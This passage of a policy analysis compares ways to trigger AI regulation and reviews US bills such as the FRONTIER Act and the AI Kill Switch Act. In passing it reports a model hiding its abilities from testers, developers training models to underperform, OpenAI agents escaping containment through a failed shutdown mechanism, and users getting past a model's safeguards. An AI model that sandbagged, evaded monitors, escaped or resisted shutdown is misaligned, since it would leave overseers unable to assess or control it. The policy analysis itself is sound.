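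A leading model can be small. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, in its list of notable frontier models in March 2025. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model of that size would need about 50 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and about 500 trillion to reach the FRONTIER Act's.

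If a model solves a hacking problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A hacker can, because the program either breaks in or doesn't, but a novice growing a virus may wait weeks to find out whether the advice worked. Inference compute therefore probably adds more to hacking ability than to practical help in a laboratory.

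Adding inference compute to the official count would not solve the problem, because customers decide how much to use after the model's release. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models at that stage. For 15 of them, the basic technology is already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are still useful as a first screen but cannot be the whole system.

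The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to correct a threshold that has become too high. The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill tells that official to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer three years from now could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained today with 10²⁶. The law would not cover the new model, and only Congress could change that.

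### A composite index

An agency could instead give every new model the same tests in mathematics, programming, science and long tasks, combine the results into one score by the method in Section 6, and apply its rules to any model that scores above a threshold. Ansari describes a related proposal by Watson for a weighted framework that accounts for sources of capability other than compute. A combined test score measures the finished model, so it reflects gains from better algorithms and reused parts. It also reflects gains from inference compute if the testers allow enough of it.

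A broad score should also be a better guide to biological ability than a hacking score is. In Section 6's example of 1,000 models, a trigger on the top 10 percent in cyber caught 47 of the 100 best in biology. That example used a rank correlation of 0.68, which is about 0.70 as an ordinary correlation. Suppose an index has an ordinary correlation of 0.85 with biological ability, and the scores again follow a bivariate normal distribution:

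| Trigger | Models flagged | Top 100 in biology caught | Other models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, top 10% | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Cyber, top 20% | 200 | 69 | 131 |
| Index, top 10% | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| Index, top 20% | 200 | 85 | 115 |

The narrow index does nearly as well as the wide cyber trigger, with half as many models to test. Widening the index to 20 percent catches 85 of the top 100, but it doubles the number of models to test, and most of the flagged models are then outside the top 100.

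The 0.85 is an assumption and is probably slightly high. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.70, the average of ten tests correlates at about 0.82 with a separate biology test, and adding more tests to the average can't raise this above 0.84. The average predicts better than a single test because the peculiarities of individual tests partly cancel out. Like a hacking test, though, the average would still be less accurate among models of about the same age.

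Developers could try to game an index in either direction. Some might train on the test questions to impress customers, which would bring weaker models under the rule. Others might submit a weak version, or train the model to do badly, to stay below the threshold. But general ability is harder to hide than hacking ability, because general ability is what the company sells. Officials could keep some questions secret and test the version that customers get. They would have more trouble with a model that hides its own ability, as GPT-6 Astra could when testers told it to.

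A general capability score also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. An official who sets a hacking threshold can point to the network that a model broke into. If a company asks why the threshold on a general index is 155 and not 160, the official has no comparable answer, and the choice may depend on lobbying or on how many models the agency has staff to examine.

### Distance from the leading model

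*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones "whose performance is no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" and calls for independent auditors to examine the companies that build them. A government could turn this definition into a trigger by taking the leading model's index score from twelve months ago and covering every newer model that scores at least as high. If the leading score rose from 145 to 160 over the year, the threshold would now be 145.

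This threshold rises without new legislation, and developers know it in advance because it depends on last year's models. The best open models were less than a year behind in hacking when AISI compared them, so the threshold would also cover strong open models, which the American framework reportedly leaves out. However, the result depends on the choice of tests, since a model might be three months behind in programming and fourteen months behind in science.

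A dangerous model doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. Suppose models that score 150 can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The rule covers these models at first, but a year after the leading model passes 150, it starts to exempt new models at that level. By then many more companies can probably build them cheaply, and some may publish the model files.

A fixed floor would solve this problem. Once testers had found that models above some level were dangerous, the government would keep covering those models however far they fell behind newer ones. The number of covered models would then grow every year, so the government would need to handle routine cases quickly, perhaps by accepting earlier results from closely similar models.

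### Company size and spending

Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine a company's practices as a whole, because testing individual models misses risks from the company's computer systems, hardware and management. Harm can come from a model that the company never releases. The escape at OpenAI in September 2026 fits this argument, since it depended on a gap in the network filters and a shutdown mechanism that failed. The audits they propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

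They propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. The next level, for the companies closest to the state of the art, gives auditors more access to confidential information so that they rely less on what the company tells them. The top two aren't yet feasible. This system lets a broad trigger cover many companies without imposing the same burden on all of them.

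Tests of company size can also spare small developers, for whom a fixed cost is a bigger share of income. The FRONTIER Act imposes its heavier duties on a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. If an audit cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a company that barely met both tests would pay $6 million over that period, or 12 percent of its revenue but only 0.6 percent of its AI spending. A company that size could probably afford the audit.

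An earlier draft used revenue alone. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this the "Ilya loophole", because a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales could train frontier models without any obligations. The post praised the FRONTIER Act for closing the loophole, but the Act closes it only partly, because a laboratory must meet both tests before the heavier duties apply. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have to report serious incidents and publish information about any model it deployed, but it would not need a safety framework or a yearly audit.

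A company's size is also a poor guide to what its models can do. The university spin-off in Section 3 would fall below any threshold based on revenue or spending, although its DNA model could redesign viruses. So would a small firm that downloads a powerful open model and removes its safeguards.

### A broad screen followed by specific tests

The measures have different weaknesses, so a government could combine them by covering any model that exceeded either a compute threshold or a threshold on an index. The compute threshold would give officials notice before training ended, and the index would catch efficient models that fell below the compute threshold. Every covered model would then be tested in each named risk domain, for its behaviour as well as its abilities, and the developer's duties would depend on the results.

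Specialised models need a separate route, because nearly all of them would fail the broad screen. The table shows how the design might treat four imaginary models:

| Model | Broad screen | Result of specific tests | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that is mediocre at hacking but good at biology | Passes | High in biology | Biology filters, outside tests of safeguards, identity checks for researchers who need fuller access |
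| A model built for programming | Passes | High in cyber | Cyber filters, early access for defenders, stronger containment during tests |
| A large model with ordinary results | Passes | Not high in any domain | Publication of the results, with no delay |
| A small DNA model trained on dangerous human viruses | Fails, but enters by the separate route | High in biology | Limits on who can download or use it |

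Matching duties to dangers matters because a safeguard against one danger can be useless against another. Early access gives defenders time to patch software. But if officials put the biological chatbot through the process in the cyber order, the month of early access might achieve very little, because hospitals can't fix weaknesses in their patients' immune systems the way defenders fix software.

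Testing every named domain would also reduce laboratories' incentive to focus on the one danger that officials measure, as described in Section 2. They could still neglect dangers that have no test, unless the rule also required them to look for other dangers, as the European Code does.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes organising the testing much as the combined design does. The government would do most of the checking and accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, it would assign one verifier to each covered risk domain, so that biologists could examine biological risk and security specialists could examine hacking. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, a danger that outsiders would struggle to measure from a finished product.

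**Specialised models.** One option is to revive the lower compute threshold that Biden's order set for models trained on biological sequences. Another is a trigger for models trained on data about dangerous human viruses. If biological models generally learn about a family of viruses only from data on that family, as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models mostly did, this trigger could exempt most other biological models. Someone could still retrain an exempt model on data about those viruses, so the rule would also have to apply to anyone who did so.

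### Adding a biological trigger beside the cyber one

A simpler reform would keep the hacking test and add a second trigger for biology. That trigger would need a measure like SecureBio's index of biology tests. A president could make this change by amending the order, and a health agency could run the tests.

For biology alone, a direct test can identify more of the best models than a general index. Suppose a biology test has a rank correlation of 0.90 with real biological ability. According to the table in Section 6, a trigger that flags the top 10 percent of models on this test would catch 70 of the 100 best, compared with 62 for a general index that also flags 10 percent.

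The wide index catches 85 of the top 100 models, but those 85 must still take the same imperfect biology test, which misses 30 of the 100. The combined design would catch between 55 models, if the two steps miss entirely different ones, and 70, if the test also misses all 15 that the index misses. The true figure is probably toward the upper end, because both steps tend to miss borderline models. Adding a screen can't make the biology test catch more models unless testers use the time they save to run a better test.

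The screen's advantage is that it reduces testing. Separate triggers for cyber and biology require 2,000 tests, two for each of the 1,000 models. The combined design requires a general score for every model, much of which developers produce anyway, plus 800 specific tests, four for each of 200 models, and it covers twice as many dangers. The saving would be small for written tests that a computer can mark in an hour, but large for a trial with human participants or a long search for ways around a model's safeguards.

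Separate triggers for biology and hacking would do nothing about a model that deceives its developer, and officials would have to write and agree on another trigger for each new danger. Developers would also have to supply a version of every model without safeguards, so that refusals did not distort the biology scores. The combined design would require this only for models capable enough to pass the general screen. A government wouldn't need that screen if it worried only about hacking and biology and could test every model cheaply.

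A biological trigger does handle specialised models better. If officials gave the test to those that can answer it in some form, they might find a dangerous one that no general index would pick out. They would probably need different tests for chatbots and DNA models, since a DNA model can't answer questions about laboratory work.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three bills in the Congress that ends in early January 2027 use some form of general trigger. The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate one, with duties that build up over three tiers:

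| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report serious incidents; publish a report on each new model when deploying it |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
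| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. The government could license only verification organisations that were independent of the AI industry. It could also form panels of experts on specific catastrophic risks to advise on licences. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office.

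The bill's list of dangers resembles California's but is wider in two ways. It counts expert help with a "cyber weapon" alongside help with biological and other weapons, so the definition could still cover the risk of an attack on hospitals even if a criminal gang supervised every step. It also treats any loss of control as a reportable incident, whether or not someone is hurt. Like California's law, it leaves out mass manipulation, and it covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so the spin-off's DNA model would be exempt.

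The biological chatbot from Section 3 would be covered regardless of its hacking score. A developer in the large tier would have to set risk thresholds, assess the model against them, and bring in a third party to help. But the developer would choose the thresholds itself, subject to minimum federal requirements for safety frameworks, which officials would have 180 days to write.

LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 and records no further action by early September. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the bill and, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)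 describes a September 16 letter in which ten members of both parties urged House leaders to act on AI legislation before "true catastrophes occur".

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, measures compute in dollars. It covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself would therefore have no duties under the act for that model.

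A price threshold becomes looser as computing gets cheaper. Suppose renting a chip for an hour costs $2.50 and the chip performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in that time. Then $100 million buys 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price halves, a developer can train a model with twice as many operations, 1.2 × 10²⁶, without crossing the threshold. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year. The updates must take account of the need to cover companies whose work could advance hacking or weapons capabilities.

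Companies under the bill would have to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down completely. This duty suits a general trigger because a shutdown can help with many kinds of danger. But it works only while the company controls the system, so it would not reach copies of an open model on other people's computers.

The government could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", such as a system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing goals nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Incidents during "structured testing" don't count. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the attack began during a structured test.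 A court might decide that the exception ended when OpenAI's agents broke out, but the bill's text doesn't settle this. The problem with Fable 5 was that users had found a way past its safeguards, which the bill doesn't list as a covered incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a stricter rule. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to join before release. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, with penalties of at least $1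 million a day for violations. The bill counts publishing an open model as deployment, so developers would have to join the programme before releasing files that they could not recall.

Any of these bills not enacted before this Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are already preparing a new proposal, and published an outline of broad AI safety legislation on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

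### The case that general triggers overreach

A general trigger covers many models that pose no unusual danger. In the 1,000-model example, the wide index flags 200 models, and 115 of them are outside the top 100 in biology. Some of those 115 will be dangerous in other ways, but probably not most. If the government held each one for up to 30 days, the public would get many useful products later, and the developers would lose sales to foreign competitors.

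Supporters can answer that the screen need not delay releases, because officials could test a model while the developer prepared to release it and hold back only those that did badly in a particular domain. This works only if the government has enough testers. If it doesn't, a broad trigger creates a queue, and a narrow one may find more real problems with the same staff.

Broad rules are also hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international approaches up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. California's law, now in force, and New York's, which takes effect in January, both have general triggers, but they probably passed partly because they impose light duties. A bill that combines a general trigger with strict duties may not pass.

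Vague standards are a separate problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model might save 200 lives through better diagnoses but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so the model would pass if verifiers compared only expected lives saved and lost. Many people would reject that trade, and the bill gives verifiers little guidance on how cautious to be. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether it broke into a test network.

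### Who would hold the power

An official who can examine models only for hacking has limited grounds to interfere with a company. A general trigger removes that limit. Section 1 described the fear that an administration might use designations against companies it was fighting with. That fear applies more strongly to a broad rule, especially one that lets officials stop a release.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this power. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. This rule might have prevented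 the improvised use of export controls in June, although officials could still claim to be acting for a different reason.

The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker protections. A company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. If officials did not reply within five days, the request would fail. A court could still review the order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would disrupt businesses that rely on the model. Under the bill, officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of switching customers to an earlier version.

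The Senate bill would give the Department of Energy developers' most sensitive material, the weights of their models. Officials could then test a model thoroughly without relying on its developer's cooperation. But if the department kept copies of every leading company's weights in one place, a spy or hacker who got in could steal them all.

Private verifiers would spread the power, but they could become dependent on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for auditors and disclosure of financial ties. ARI would let developers choose accredited verifiers but would add government-assigned audits, so that a company could not rely entirely on a lenient verifier. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

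The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questioned whether private verifiers were needed yet. It argued that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there were only about five frontier laboratories. It was commenting on a proposal that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the strength of the check would depend on CAISI's staffing.

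Power would also move from the states to the federal government. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office cites the laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of the kind of law it means. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but states could not fill the gap with their own rules on those subjects if a later administration enforced the federal law weakly.
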